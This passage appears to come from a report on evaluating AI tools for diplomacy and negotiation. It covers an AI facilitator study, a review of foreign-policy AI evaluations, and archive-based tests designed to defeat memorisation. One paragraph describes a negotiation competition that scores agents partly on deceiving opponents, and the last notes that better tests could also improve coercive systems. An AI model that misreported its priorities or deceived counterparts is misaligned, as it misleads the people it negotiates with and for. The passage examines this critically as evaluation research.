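| Agreement rate | Yes | Yes, for each offer | Yes |
| Correct refusal | No | No | No |
| Surplus | Total value created | Share of the maximum | No |
| Division | Value each agent claimed | Each player's gain, but not how evenly groups split it | Evenness of people's experience, not of money |
| Outsiders | No | No | No |
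| Unaided people | No | Yes, from an earlier experiment | No |

Liu and colleagues compared the facilitator with the 53 rules (last column) to an AI facilitator that followed instructions written by people. The groups' tasks included dividing real money, where agreement was about the same (89.6% against 90.3%). Across all tasks, members of groups with the 53-rule facilitator reported less friction and more similar experiences. The participants were recruited in two separate rounds, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Members of a group can also feel equally comfortable with an unequal deal.

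Some tests reward behaviour that works against joint gains. The *Automated Negotiation League*, part of the long-running ANAC research competition, scores an agent on the agreement it gets and on how well it deceives its opponent. The score is useful for studying deception, but training a diplomatic tool on it would teach the tool to misreport its priorities.

### The foreign-policy gap

In a review published in July 2026, Pozniak and Sania found only 12 evaluations of AI on foreign policy. They started with 93,684 records from 2018 to April 2026, drawn from collections on machine learning, AI governance and subjects close to statecraft. They screened most of these by keyword, used language models to help classify the 1,370 strongest candidates, and checked the most relevant ones by hand. A wider group of 413 papers covered related subjects, especially cyber operations and general negotiation.

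Pozniak and Sania describe the 12 papers as about 0.015% of those screened, which overstates the gap because most of the screened papers had nothing to do with foreign policy. Twelve out of 413, or about 3%, is a fairer comparison. Pozniak and Sania also checked 500 records that the keywords had rejected and found no missed papers. Even if those records were a random sample, this check would not rule out a miss rate of 0.6%, or several hundred papers, although the broad search terms make that many misses unlikely.

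The five papers that tested real foreign-policy tasks covered military decisions, wargames, escalation, bias over territorial disputes and responses to international events. None was mainly about finding a better settlement. Pozniak and Sania complain that negotiation tests usually reduce success to one or two quantities, such as price, and rarely measure whether the terms would last. They propose a *task card* for each job, which would set out the scenario, the misleading signals in it and the information unavailable to the system. The scoring rules would separate what software can check from what experts must judge and what nobody can settle.

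### Tests from old negotiations

Better bargaining tests would need records of real negotiations, which states are least willing to release. Many states do open their files decades later. Testers could use these archives to build a set of past negotiations, giving the tool only the documents one delegation had on a given day. Historians would use both sides' internal papers to estimate what each would have accepted, and judge the tool's proposals against those estimates. The set should include failed talks, to test whether the tool declines to propose a deal when it should.

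Language models' training data probably includes the outcomes of past negotiations. A model asked to settle the Camp David dispute can propose returning the Sinai to Egypt simply by recalling the actual agreement. Testers could change the names, dates and places, ask the model to identify the negotiation, and discard every case it recognises. However, a model might still recognise a case without naming it.

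A stronger check is to change the facts so that the historical answer becomes wrong. Testers could rewrite the Camp David file so that Egypt cared mostly about canal revenue and little about the Sinai. A tool that still proposed the historical settlement would be recalling the known outcome instead of working from the file. Diplomats serving as the human comparison would need the altered files too, because they also know the history.

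Newly opened archives offer another way round the problem. The public learns a treaty's terms when governments sign it, but may not learn a delegation's private limits until its files open. Testers could ask a model to estimate those limits from documents of the time, then score its estimates against papers released after its training ended. Memoirs and leaks would spoil some cases by revealing the limits earlier. The archives are also incomplete, because censors hold papers back and some governments never open their files. Even a full record may not show what a leader would have accepted at the last minute.

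A government would also use the skill of guessing the other side's limit to capture surplus. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that better tests can improve systems for coercion, and suggest keeping sensitive tests under controlled access. For this test set, a neutral institute could hold the files, run each tool on its own computers and publish only the scores.
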